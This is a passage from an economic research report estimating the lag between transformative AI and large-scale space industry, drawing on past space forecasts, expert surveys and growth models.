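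*Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud 1986) recounts the political history. O'Neill won small NASA grants and much publicity, but the Carter administration, which took office in 1977, had little interest in large space projects. Senator William Proxmire promised "not one cent for this nutty fantasy." NASA and the Department of Energy studied power satellites from 1977 to 1980 and found that they would be very expensive but faced no major scientific or technological barrier. A bill to spend $25 million on further work passed the House in 1978 but not the Senate. In January 1980 the administration eliminated the funding. That year the Department of Energy concluded that the satellites might be an option after 2000 but that existing ways of generating electricity seemed adequate. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against spending anything on their development for a decade.

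The main causes were therefore politics and weak demand. The physicist Reiner Kümmel, who attended O'Neill's conferences, attributes the decline to O'Neill's early death as well as to fading American interest in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (2024). But O'Neill died in 1992, twelve years after the budget cut, so his death can't explain why the programme stopped. O'Neill had called his dates the earliest possible ones, on condition that work began soon. It never did, so nobody tested his engineering schedule, but the expectation that a sound enough design would attract the money proved wrong.

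His costs assumed that rockets with engines like the Space Shuttle's would carry freight to L5 for $425 a pound. The Shuttle never came close to that price. NASA originally planned up to 60 flights a year, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. By 1985 the target was 24 a year, and after the loss of Challenger in 1986 NASA lowered it to 16 and then to 10. NASA flew eight in the 1991 financial year. The Shuttle made 135 flights in 30 years, whereas a 1976 cost estimate had assumed 572.

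The cost per flight rose as the number of flights fell, because the fixed costs were spread over fewer missions. GAO compares the 1976 estimate of about $50 million a flight with $358 million in 1991, both in 1992 dollars. With a full load of roughly 55,000 pounds, the later figure comes to about $6,500 a pound to low orbit. O'Neill's figure of $425 a pound would be about $1,400 in 1992 dollars, and it was supposed to cover the much longer trip to L5. In Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), the policy researcher Roger Pielke compares an early promise of $15 million a launch with an actual average of about $1.5 billion. This exaggerates the overrun, since the promise covered only the extra cost of one more flight and the average includes the whole programme.

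The Shuttle missed its targets mainly because of its technology, and the problems were mostly in preparing it between flights. After each flight, technicians inspected the engine bearings and turbines, replaced damaged tiles among the roughly 24,000 in the heat shield, and waterproofed all of them. In the years after Challenger, preparing a shuttle took about 160 days on average, while NASA's goal was 98. Much of this work was skilled inspection and repair, which transformative AI with good robots might do faster and more cheaply.

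The forecast most relevant to an industrial explosion came from a NASA study group that met in California in the summer of 1980. It designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, and its robots would mine the soil, make parts and assemble a second factory in about a year. Ten yearly doublings would turn one factory into about a thousand. The design never had a funded programme, and NASA never set a launch date. The main obstacle was technology, because no robot in 1980 could build another robot out of rock, and none can today. Later designs, such as the physicist Philip Metzger's, start smaller and import the difficult parts from Earth.

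In the 2010s, two private companies set out to mine asteroids. Planetary Resources announced its plans in 2012 with backing from Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, and talked of having a propellant depot in space by 2020. Deep Space Industries followed in 2013 and planned to launch its first prospecting craft in 2015. Neither company sent a spacecraft to an asteroid. Planetary Resources ran short of money and sold itself to a blockchain company in 2018, and a maker of spacecraft parts bought Deep Space Industries soon afterwards. The technology was immature, but the more immediate problems were that investors would have had to wait many years for revenue and that there were almost no customers in space to buy the propellant.

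New forecasts have similar timescales to the earlier ones. In *The surprising case for space mining*, Wood-Osterwald (2026) argues that mining beyond Earth could plausibly begin in the next five to ten years. O'Neill had allowed 14 years for his first colony, and Planetary Resources eight years for its depot. Some of the reasons are new, including much cheaper launch, larger rockets and interest from makers of heavy equipment such as Caterpillar and Komatsu. But Wood-Osterwald acknowledges that materials from space still seem unlikely to compete on price with those mined on Earth, and argues for a first mine that serves other activities in space, not for large-scale space industry.

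### Cases that went faster than sceptics expected

Because of the Shuttle, many engineers believed that reusing rockets would never save money, and executives at rival companies said so publicly when SpaceX began trying. SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. Its Falcon rockets flew 31 times in 2021, 61 times in 2022 and 134 times in 2024, doubling about every 17 months. The Shuttle's planners were right that a partly reusable rocket could fly 60 times a year, but they expected the Shuttle to do it and were half a century too early.

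Large satellite constellations had a bad reputation before Starlink. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt in 1999, and Teledesic, which had planned 840 internet satellites, gave up in 2002 after launching one test satellite. Anyone judging Starlink, the internet service SpaceX announced in 2015, by those cases would have expected it to fail. SpaceX launched the first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019, when all other operators combined had about 2,000 working satellites in orbit. It launched its 10,000th Starlink satellite in October 2025, an average of more than 1,500 a year.

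Both successes came from SpaceX, which has also had failures. In 2017 it said that it aimed to land cargo on Mars in 2022, but it did not. Unlike the Mars plan, reusable boosters and Starlink had a source of revenue. Starlink sold internet access to people on Earth, who already wanted it. SpaceX solved the problem of demand that had hurt the Shuttle, partly by using its reusable rockets to launch its own Starlink satellites.

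War production shows how fast physical industry can grow when demand is almost unlimited. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, a target many people thought absurd. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled every year on average, which is the rate Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest for the first robot factories. Shipyards took 244 days to build the first Liberty ship, a standard wartime freighter, but within two years the average was around 40.

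Those factories had advantages that a lunar industry would lack. Carmakers converted existing plants, the Depression had left workers and machines idle, and roads, mines and power stations were already in place. Growth also stopped as soon as the government stopped ordering, and aircraft production collapsed after 1945. Similarly, the Apollo programme went from a presidential speech to a Moon landing in eight years, but nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. A government willing to pay can compress decades of development into a few years, but neither case suggests that the industry will keep growing once the government stops funding it.

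### What a reference class can show

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their results can serve as a starting estimate. The obvious class here is ambitious forecasts of activity in space, but the estimate varies widely depending on which forecasts are included.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from few cases, shows how much the choice of forecasts matters. If *s* of *n* earlier attempts succeeded, the rule estimates the next one's chance of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). O'Neill's colonies, the power satellites, the Shuttle's flight rate, the lunar factory and the asteroid companies all failed, so with these five cases the next forecast has a one in seven chance. Adding two successes, reusable boosters and Starlink, raises the chance to one in three. Communications satellites arguably belong on the list too,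 since Arthur C. Clarke proposed relays in high orbit in 1945 and a commercial one entered service twenty years later. Adding them and satellite navigation raises the chance to five in eleven.

The five failures are also not independent. O'Neill's colonies depended on selling power satellites, and both depended on cheap flights by rockets like the Shuttle. If these three count as one failure, the original list has three cases instead of five, and the estimate rises from one in seven to one in five.

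The examples here can show what has gone wrong and what has gone right, but they can't give a reliable success rate, because well-known cases are a selected sample. People remember O'Neill because his plan was spectacular, and writers who want to make a point about hype choose the asteroid companies for the same reason. A correct forecast that a weather satellite would work on time attracts less interest. The fast cases are selected too, since SpaceX is famous for surviving when most new rocket companies did not. A fair test would collect every serious forecast made in a given year, before anyone knew the results, and count how many came true.

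Even a complete list would describe projects that people designed, built, inspected and argued over. Transformative AI would make such labour and attention abundant, so its effect on the lag depends on how much of the past delay came from a shortage of them. That shortage probably caused most of the delay to the self-replicating factory, whose design needed an enormous amount of engineering and robots far better than any that existed. Transformative AI could do much of that work. It would have helped only partly with Shuttle maintenance, because inspections would have been faster but the heat shield would still have been fragile.

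Power satellites failed because Congress could fund other electricity research and utilities could burn coal, and cleverer engineers would not have changed that. AI could make the satellites much cheaper, but it could also make solar panels on the ground cheaper, and buyers would still compare the two. The asteroid companies needed investors who would wait and customers who did not yet exist. A much richer world might have more money for long-term investments, but it would also have more places on Earth to invest it.

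AI could also create demand for space industry, for example if computing became cheaper in orbit than on the ground. SpaceX's launch rate rose so quickly because the company had a paying use for the flights. If factories or power plants in space had a comparable use, the 1970s would be a poor guide to how quickly they would be built. Without one, abundant labour would produce better designs for things that nobody had agreed to buy, and O'Neill was in roughly that position in 1980.

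## What economists, forecasters and space analysts expect

Several people who know this history have published expectations for space. They usually give an order of events or a rough number of decades, and few state what they assume about AI. Economists have been surveyed about growth in a world with very capable AI, but the surveys did not cover space. An estimate of the lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry that is based on expert opinion has to combine these two sets of forecasts.

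### Robin Hanson's "several centuries"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has doubted for years that people will settle space soon. In remarks that Econlib (2008) reprinted, he predicted that people would colonise Antarctica and the oceans "long before" space. He argued that those places are far less harsh and have plenty of sunlight and materials, which are the main resources in space.

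Twelve years later, in *We Colonize The Sun First*, Hanson (2020) gave a rough date for when the economy beyond Earth would become larger than the economy on it. He expected it to remain a small fraction of the total as long as businesses gained a lot from being close together, energy and raw materials cost only a few per cent of income, and human bodies were fragile and suited to Earth. With energy and materials costing so little, few firms would move far to get them more cheaply. Continued growth would eventually make Earth run short, probably of energy first, since people can recycle materials but not energy. He thought that was probably at least several centuries away at recent growth rates.

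Hanson's milestone, an off-Earth economy larger than Earth's, is much more demanding than 1% of world output. An off-Earth economy with a 1% share would still have to grow about a hundredfold relative to Earth's to reach it, so large-scale space industry could arrive long before the date Hanson had in mind.

The estimate of several centuries also assumes that growth stays at recent rates, which Hanson does not expect. He thinks human-level robots will probably appear before Earth runs short of resources. They might be run by "ems", his word for computer emulations of human brains. In *The Age of Em*, he compares past eras of growth and suggests, roughly, that an em economy would double in less than a month. The world economy has lately doubled about every 16 years, so three centuries of growth is about 19 doublings. At one doubling a month, the same argument about resources gives a wait of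 about 19 months with advanced AI, instead of centuries.

Robots would change two of Hanson's three conditions. They can tolerate vacuum, and he expects energy and hardware to make up a large share of a robot economy's costs. Clumping would probably still matter, though he is unsure how much. The more it matters, the longer off-Earth activity will stay near Earth, even if other places have more energy. That is a reason to expect factories in orbit or on the Moon before factories near the Sun, but space industry could still start early.

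One commenter in *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimated, using energy alone, that energy use could double about ten more times before people were using most of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would take a few centuries at the current rate, but the commenter expected growth to speed up enough to approach the limit within this century. Forethought puts current use at about 0.01% of that sunlight, which would leave room for about 13 doublings.

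Hanson has also suggested measuring the time until such events in economic growth rather than years, which avoids guessing when growth will accelerate. *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units* (Hanson 2020) reports 20 Twitter polls that asked how much more the world economy would grow before various things happened. The answers implied a 13% chance that the off-Earth economy never overtakes Earth's, which Hanson thought too high because the universe outside Earth clearly has more resources. The polls drew only 95 to 175 responses each, from whoever happened to see them. The answers are also a poor guide to dates, since at constant growth they put the year when AI earns nine times as much as humans between 2165 and 2181.

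The method is more useful than the results because it separates disagreements about space from disagreements about how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose two people agree that large-scale space industry will come when the economy is a hundred times larger than it was when transformative AI arrived. The one who expects growth to continue at the recent rate will put the lag at 104 years, while the one who expects the economy to double every year will put it at less than seven.

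### When mining might start

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith became sceptics while researching their book *A City on Mars*. They told Planetary Radio in 2023 that they had promised their editor a book about what was coming "in the next few decades", but concluded that "it's not that close". They did not give an alternative estimate. Zach Weinersmith mentioned "10,000 years in the future" in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but only to concede that asteroid resources might matter someday, so it would be unfair to treat this as a forecast.

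His first reason is that the asteroid belt is farther away than Mars, which takes six months to reach. Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble, and none are solid platinum. Only about a dozen are both rich in platinum-group metals and fairly easy to reach. Many refining processes also rely on gravity. Earth contains far more valuable material than the belt, and miners can reach it by digging.

Weinersmith is equally doubtful about solar power from space. A panel in orbit might produce ten times as much power as one on the ground, but he put the price of launch at about $2,000 per kilogram and the weight of a panel at about 20 kilograms, so launching one would cost about $40,000. Ten panels on the ground, at an illustrative $400 each including installation, would provide the same power for $4,000.

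This calculation depends heavily on the price of launch. Wood-Osterwald cites an estimate that SpaceX's own cost to launch Starship, its new fully reusable rocket, could fall to $67 per kilogram. Launching the same panel would then cost $1,340. At the $300 per kilogram that Terzi and Nicoli project for 2040, it would cost $6,000, and putting the panel on the ground would still be cheaper. Weinersmith's other objections would apply at any launch price: panels in orbit need radiators to get rid of heat, radiation and debris damage them, and the power needs a large receiver on the ground.

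Many of the Weinersmiths' arguments concern people living in space and matter less for robots, but one about computer chips applies to robots too. Zach Weinersmith points out that making advanced chips takes a global economy and a great deal of water, while the chips weigh very little. Settlers on Mars would therefore have no incentive to make their own. Robot factories would probably import chips as well, and the supply from Earth could then limit how fast the factories could grow.

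Mining analysts also put space last. *Mining's next boom is off the map* (Els, 2026) describes an outlook to 2050 by the research firm BMI, which expects miners to move into the Arctic, then onto the deep seabed and "eventually" beyond Earth's orbit, "the long-dated option". This resembles Hanson's order from 2008, but Els takes some account of AI, noting that autonomous machines already make harsh places cheaper to explore and mine. That applies to the Arctic and the seabed too, so better robots would not necessarily move space up the list. But robots would also need metal, and Els expects robotics to become the next decade's chokepoint for metals, with a tipping point when humanoid robots begin building humanoid robots. An industrial explosion might therefore use up the easier deposits sooner.

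In December 2026 the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, reported that most metals are more concentrated in Earth's ores than in asteroids. Colliander (2026), in *Asteroider värda biljoner?*, adds that cheaper rockets make it easier to launch mining equipment, but also materials from Earth. A fall in launch costs that made it affordable to mine lunar water or asteroid metal for customers in orbit would therefore also lower the price of the main alternative, supplies from Earth. Such mines would have a larger advantage with customers on the Moon, where deliveries from Earth cost much more.

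The main opposing forecast is Wood-Osterwald's, that mining could begin within five to ten years. Wood-Osterwald acknowledges three traditional obstacles: nobody had a clear use for the materials, little is known about what lies beneath the surface of the Moon or asteroids, and everything costs too much. But Wood-Osterwald argues that planned exploration now provides a use for the materials and that launch costs are certain to keep falling. According to Zach Weinersmith, launch prices fell by 90–99% between 1957 and about 1970 but then barely fell for some forty years, which is a reason to be less certain that they will keep falling.

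The lack of geological knowledge is harder to fix quickly. Only a small part of the Moon has been physically surveyed in detail, and spacecraft have visited few asteroids. Experts told S&P Global in 2024 that missions to bring material back from asteroids would take at least five years. To return anything within Wood-Osterwald's ten years, a company would have to start by about 2031. The first cargoes would also be small compared with a year's production on Earth, even though the asteroid 1986 DA alone may hold over 5,000 years' supply of platinum. A commentary on the news site SpaceWar predicts only small experiments in the next 10 to 20 years, such as extracting a little water ice for fuel.

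Wood-Osterwald and Weinersmith disagree less than their tone suggests. Wood-Osterwald accepts that materials from space are unlikely to compete on cost with those mined on Earth, and Weinersmith accepts that asteroid material might be useful for building a giant spaceship in space. Their disagreement is about whether anyone will be buying materials in space within a decade.

The table sets these expectations beside one by Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that Fortune (2026) reported.

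| Forecaster | Milestone | When | What the forecast assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, in Fortune | More AI computing launched each year than the total on Earth | About 2031 | Enormous demand for AI computing |
| Wood-Osterwald | First mining beyond Earth | About 2031–2036 | No transformative AI |
| SpaceWar | Small tests of asteroid mining | Next 10–20 years | Large-scale mining needs much better robots |
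| BMI, in Els | Mining beyond Earth's orbit | "Eventually", after the Arctic and seabed | More automation |
| The Weinersmiths | Space settlement | Later than the next few decades | No transformative AI |
| Hanson | Off-Earth economy overtakes Earth's | At least several centuries at recent growth rates | Much sooner if robots speed up growth |

Of the forecasts in the table, only Musk's would bring large-scale space industry within a decade, and it concerns computers rather than mines. The others mostly describe a world where people still design, build and repair things, so they are weak evidence for a lag of centuries once machines can do that work.

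### A survey about advanced AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to assume very capable AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in the AI industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average and experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than answers to a typical poll.

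Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey. Most of the economists study growth and technological change, 24 work on AI, and just two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented kinds of economist, but this barely changed the results.

They described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was.

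| Scenario | Research and office work | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes good literature reviews and does half of day-long freelance programming jobs | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells; AI does almost all five-day programming jobs | Wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
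| Rapid | Years of research take months or days; AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks | Can help in any home or factory in the world | 14.0% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, describes the robots in the rapid scenario in more detail. They do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, and they do every task in autonomous factories. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an ability only if AI could match today's human workers on cost and reliability.

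The rapid scenario therefore assumes that something close to transformative AI arrives in 2030, so forecasts for 2050 under it describe the economy about twenty years later. Although the survey is about GDP, this makes it more relevant to the lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry than most forecasts of space mining.

The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. Respondents also gave a low forecast, which they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high forecast, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Each range below runs from a group's median low forecast to its median high forecast.

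| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all scenarios considered | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Range, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States, but the country grew faster than that over the ten years from 1992 to 2001. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 55% of adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now, and they attributed only about half of the fall to AI.

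Their written explanations overlap heavily with the case for slow diffusion. Some pointed out that productivity rose only decades after electricity, cars and computers spread. Others noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, or that an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change would cancel some of the benefit. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has. A few thought rapid AI might lower GDP by causing war or social collapse, or by leading many people to stop working.

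So many economists relied on the history of electricity and computers that their forecast of slow adoption isn't independent evidence for it. The forecast mostly shows that people who know this history expect adoption to be slow again, even with robots that can work in any factory.

Karger and colleagues also tested why the forecasts differed. Most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less came from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people mostly agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy and disagree about whether it will arrive.

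On the median figures, an economist who became certain of the rapid scenario but accepted the median view of its effects would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point, from 2.5% to 3.5%. An economist who still gave the scenario a 14% chance but came to expect 30% growth in it would raise their average forecast to about 6%. Economists may now think rapid progress is more likely than they did when the survey closed in February 2026, but on these figures that alone would hardly change their growth forecasts for 2050.

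### What 3.5% growth implies for space

Karger and colleagues did not ask about space, so any conclusion about it is an inference. At 3.5% annual growth, the US economy would roughly double between 2030 and 2050. Most of the added output would presumably go to familiar things such as housing, health care and computing, which leaves little room for a vast new industry in space.

Even so, respondents would not have needed to change their GDP forecasts to allow for a space industry worth 1% of output. The Forecasting Research Institute puts real US GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, compared with $43.7 trillion in the economists' all-scenarios forecast. One per cent of the larger figure is about $0.55 trillion, a twentieth of the difference between the two. If space industry grew from almost nothing to 1% of GDP over twenty years, it would add about 0.05 percentage points a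 year to growth.

The harder part would be growing that fast from such a small base. If the world economy grew at 3.5% a year from today's $115 trillion, 1% of output in 2050 would be about $2.7 trillion. To reach that, in-space servicing and lunar business, which together earned $668 million in 2025, would have to grow about 4,000-fold, or 39% a year for 25 years. In-space servicing grew slightly faster than that in 2025, but electric motors in American factories averaged only 21% a year between 1889 and 1929.

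The survey is stronger evidence against the fast view of industry in general. Even at 7% a year, the top of the economists' range, output doubles about every ten years, whereas Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that the first robot factories would double in one year. Most of the economists evidently did not expect an industrial explosion by 2050, either on Earth or in space.

Their growth rates, combined with Hanson's argument, could produce a lag of centuries. This assumes that industry moves off Earth only when energy runs short, and that energy use grows as fast as the economy. Forethought's figures suggest two possible limits on energy use. The lower is a hundred times present use, which would need only a small part of Earth's surface for solar power. The higher is ten thousand times present use, or roughly all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

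| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time (years) | Years to the lower limit | Years to the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Economists' median, rapid scenario | 20 | 134 | 268 |
| 5.3% | AI experts' median, rapid scenario | 13 | 89 | 178 |
| 9.3% | Top of the AI experts' range | 8 | 52 | 104 |
| 30% | A common benchmark for explosive growth | 2.6 | 18 | 35 |
| 100% | Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories | 1 | 7 | 13 |

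These waits are based on applying US growth rates to the whole world, and they would be longer if energy use continued to grow more slowly than output. At the economists' median forecast, Earth would not run short of energy for one to three centuries after advanced AI. This is probably the best argument for a lag that long that is based on a published forecast. But the argument holds only if nobody builds a large space industry before then for another reason. A government might want one for military advantage, or companies might find computing cheaper in orbit.

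### Whether the respondents took the scenario seriously enough

Many researchers who expect fast growth would say that the economists did not really imagine the rapid scenario. If robots can do every task in a factory as cheaply and reliably as people, a company can increase production by building more robots, without waiting for more workers. Some growth models under those conditions give rates far above 3.5%. It is also odd for labour force participation to fall only to 55% in a world where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

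An economist could fully accept the scenario and still reasonably forecast modest growth for 2035. Karger and colleagues told the economists that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties in fitting AI into organisations might delay its use. People might also keep jobs because customers prefer a human or the law requires one. These reasons are weaker for the late 2040s, because by then robots would have been as cheap as workers for more than fifteen years, and a single country or company that avoided the delays could have grown far larger than its rivals.

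Some respondents also expected much faster growth than the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled each group's forecasts into one distribution and capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers would not dominate their measure of disagreement. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' distribution reached the cap at its 90th percentile, and some experts forecast growth well above 10%. An industrial explosion would be in this upper tail. The economists' median of 3.5% shows that most of them consider an explosion unlikely, but not how long space industry would take if one happened.

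No group has shown that it can forecast this kind of outcome. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that were settled within a few years, but the figures for 2050 will take decades to check. If AI progress is slower than in the rapid scenario, nobody will ever be able to check the forecasts that assumed that scenario.

### Why GDP is a poor guide to dates

Epoch AI objects to using GDP at all to judge how far people would expand into space. If advanced AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, that figure wouldn't show whether people had spread to the stars, because an economy could grow that much by producing many different things. SpaceX, for example, transformed the launch business within a decade, but commercial launch revenue in 2025 was only $6.2 billion, or about 0.005% of world output, so someone who looked only at GDP would have missed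 the change.

Real GDP can also be misleading when technology changes quickly. Statisticians weight each product by its price, so a product that becomes very cheap counts for less even if people use far more of it. Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could even fall during what people would ordinarily call an economic explosion. Some of the survey's most optimistic respondents also said it was unclear whether economic expansion into space would count towards US GDP, and a few doubted that the United States would still exist.

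This objection is weaker against the 1% mark, which is itself a share of output, than against estimates of physical milestones, such as the first lunar factory that can build another one. That factory could run for years before its output was large enough to appear in national statistics.

Epoch AI's alternative is to estimate dates for particular technologies directly. A researcher defines a technology precisely, then states assumptions about AI, for example that each AI worker can replace one remote worker and runs on one H100, a common AI chip. The researcher then estimates how long those AI workers would need, or what resources they would use. Changing the assumptions would show which ones matter most. For space industry, the assumptions would have to include the number of AI workers, the number of robots available at the start and the price of launch.

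Apart from Damon Binder's solar power design, hardly any published work estimates how long after advanced AI large-scale space industry would arrive. Hanson gives a milestone and explains how robots change growth, but he doesn't estimate how long anything would take to build. Wood-Osterwald gives a milestone and a date but doesn't consider transformative AI. Karger and colleagues set out their assumptions about AI carefully, but they asked about the whole economy rather than space industry.

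The closest older work is exploratory engineering, in which researchers use known physics to design machines that nobody can build yet. Epoch AI cites the physicist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. It also cites Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked through the physics of self-copying probes and of dismantling planets for materials. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. The Weinersmiths and the mining analysts expect much smaller projects to take far longer.

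Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples of exploratory engineering, and that including failed attempts might make the record look much worse. It also says the method can find a plausible route to a technology "given enough resources", but this doesn't show when anyone will provide them. O'Neill's colonies were exploratory engineering, and Congress never funded them. An estimate made this way would give the shortest lag the engineering allows, and finding customers and money would add to it. Armstrong and Sandberg asked how fast people could expand into space if they tried, while Hanson asked when it would pay, which explains much of the gap between their decades and his centuries.

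## Economic models of growth, capital and mining in space

Whether space industry is worth investing in depends on what else people could do with the same money and machines. Economists can use models to compare these options, although most of the useful models come from research on AI and growth that does not cover space.

### How a fixed input limits output

Suppose that making something takes two inputs. AI and robots provide one of them, *M*, in any amount, and the other, *F*, is fixed. Economists describe how inputs turn into output, *Y*, with a production function. A simple one for inputs that substitute poorly for each other is

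*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*M* + 0.5/*F*).

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Raising *M* to 10 raises output to 1.8, and raising it to 1,000 raises output to just under 2. Output can never pass 2, however many robots there are, because *F* stays at 1.

The ceiling depends on the weight given to the automated input and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The weight and the elasticity are both 0.5 in this function. At an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling.

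| Automated input (*M*) | Output: elasticity 0.5, weight 50% | Output: elasticity 0.5, weight 90% | Output: elasticity 1, weight 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 9.9 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |

With equal weights, the ceiling rises from 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. Economists who agree that a bottleneck exists can therefore still disagree enormously about how much it matters. Nobody can measure the elasticity for an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, because there has never been one. Growth can also be fast before an economy reaches its ceiling. An economy that could only ever grow tenfold could still grow by 30% a year for almost nine years.

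*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises a well-known model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In some versions, AI automates nearly everything but growth stays modest, because the remaining tasks are essential and hard to speed up. Economists call these Baumol effects. They also make the scarce input more expensive. In the simple function above, the fixed input *F* earns 99% of all income once *M* reaches 100. Its owners would be very rich, and everyone else would have a strong reason to make more of it or find a way around it. If they doubled *F* every ten years, output would eventually double every ten years too.

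For space industry, *F* might be test time, launch capacity or advanced chips. A company with cheap robots could run a hundred two-year tests side by side. People can also build more launch pads and chip factories, though these take a long time. The lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry therefore depends less on the ceiling than on how quickly people can increase whatever is scarcest.

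### Why growth estimates range from under 1% to over 30%

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of how much AI would raise productivity, about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work tasks that AI could profitably do in that time, a little under 5%, by the average saving on those tasks, about 15%. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the physicist Damon Binder, cites him for the common view among economists that AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best.

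The bottleneck function gives a similar result. If the automated input has a weight of only 5%, output rises by just 5.3% even if that input becomes infinitely productive. This result applies to AI that does a small share of tasks, so it has little bearing on the years after transformative AI, which by definition does most of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can broadly replace human workers. They ask whether it would cause explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. One of their models is

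*Y* = *A* × *L*⁰·⁷ × *K*⁰·³,

where *L* is the number of workers, human or AI, *K* is the stock of capital, and *A* is the level of technology, which stays constant. People can build more AI workers in the same way that they build more machines, so both inputs grow with investment. If the economy invests 20% of its output, growth passes 30% a year once an AI worker costs less than about $15,000 to build. From hardware prices in 2023 and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000.

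That figure covers computing but not a robot body. If each AI worker also needed a $50,000 robot, the economy would have to invest about 56% of its output to grow at the same rate, a larger share than almost any country has ever invested. The model is therefore more convincing for office work than for mining, at least until robots become cheap.

In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, research improves technology and growth accelerates over time, even if doubling every machine and building raises output by only about 60%. Growth can therefore accelerate even if some land is fixed. But both models assume that inputs substitute for one another fairly well. They deal with bottlenecks separately and conclude that bottleneck arguments do not rule out explosive growth, because their proponents rarely specify how low the limit is.

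They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Since that estimate requires both events, their odds of explosive growth given widespread automation must be higher. If they thought automation was 80% likely, for example, the figure would be about 62%. They warn against high confidence, partly because they are using the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

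Binder's series takes the bottleneck argument more literally than either estimate. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each sector buys from every other sector, and assumes that every sector keeps using its inputs in their present proportions, so steel can't replace copper at all. This should be a hard test for fast growth, but once robots and computers replace workers, no input is in fixed supply, because factories make all the machines and people can build more factories.

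At its maximum growth rate, the economy then doubles in about seven months with present energy sources, or about 17 months on ordinary solar panels. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, summarises this as a doubling roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar gave the same tentative figure for the first robot factories. The two estimates use different methods, although Davidson commented on Binder's work.

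These are upper limits because they assume that factories run at emergency levels and that people reinvest all output instead of consuming it. The economy would also have to shift towards making machines, so the first doubling of energy production might take about four years. A fair criticism, made in a note posted with Forethought's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse, 2026), is that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The interview's listed topics include why competition makes restraint unstable. If it does, an industrial explosion is more likely, because anyone who held back would risk falling behind.

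### Why fast growth on Earth could starve space of capital

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about $1 billion and brought back roughly 120 grams of asteroid seven years after launch, which gives some idea of how long investors in space mining might have to wait. An investor who could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere, and who must wait *T* years for a single payoff with probability *p*, needs that payoff to be at least

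(1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

times the outlay. The table shows this multiple for a project that is certain to succeed.

| Years until payoff | 5% required return | 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 14 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 51 | 32,768 |

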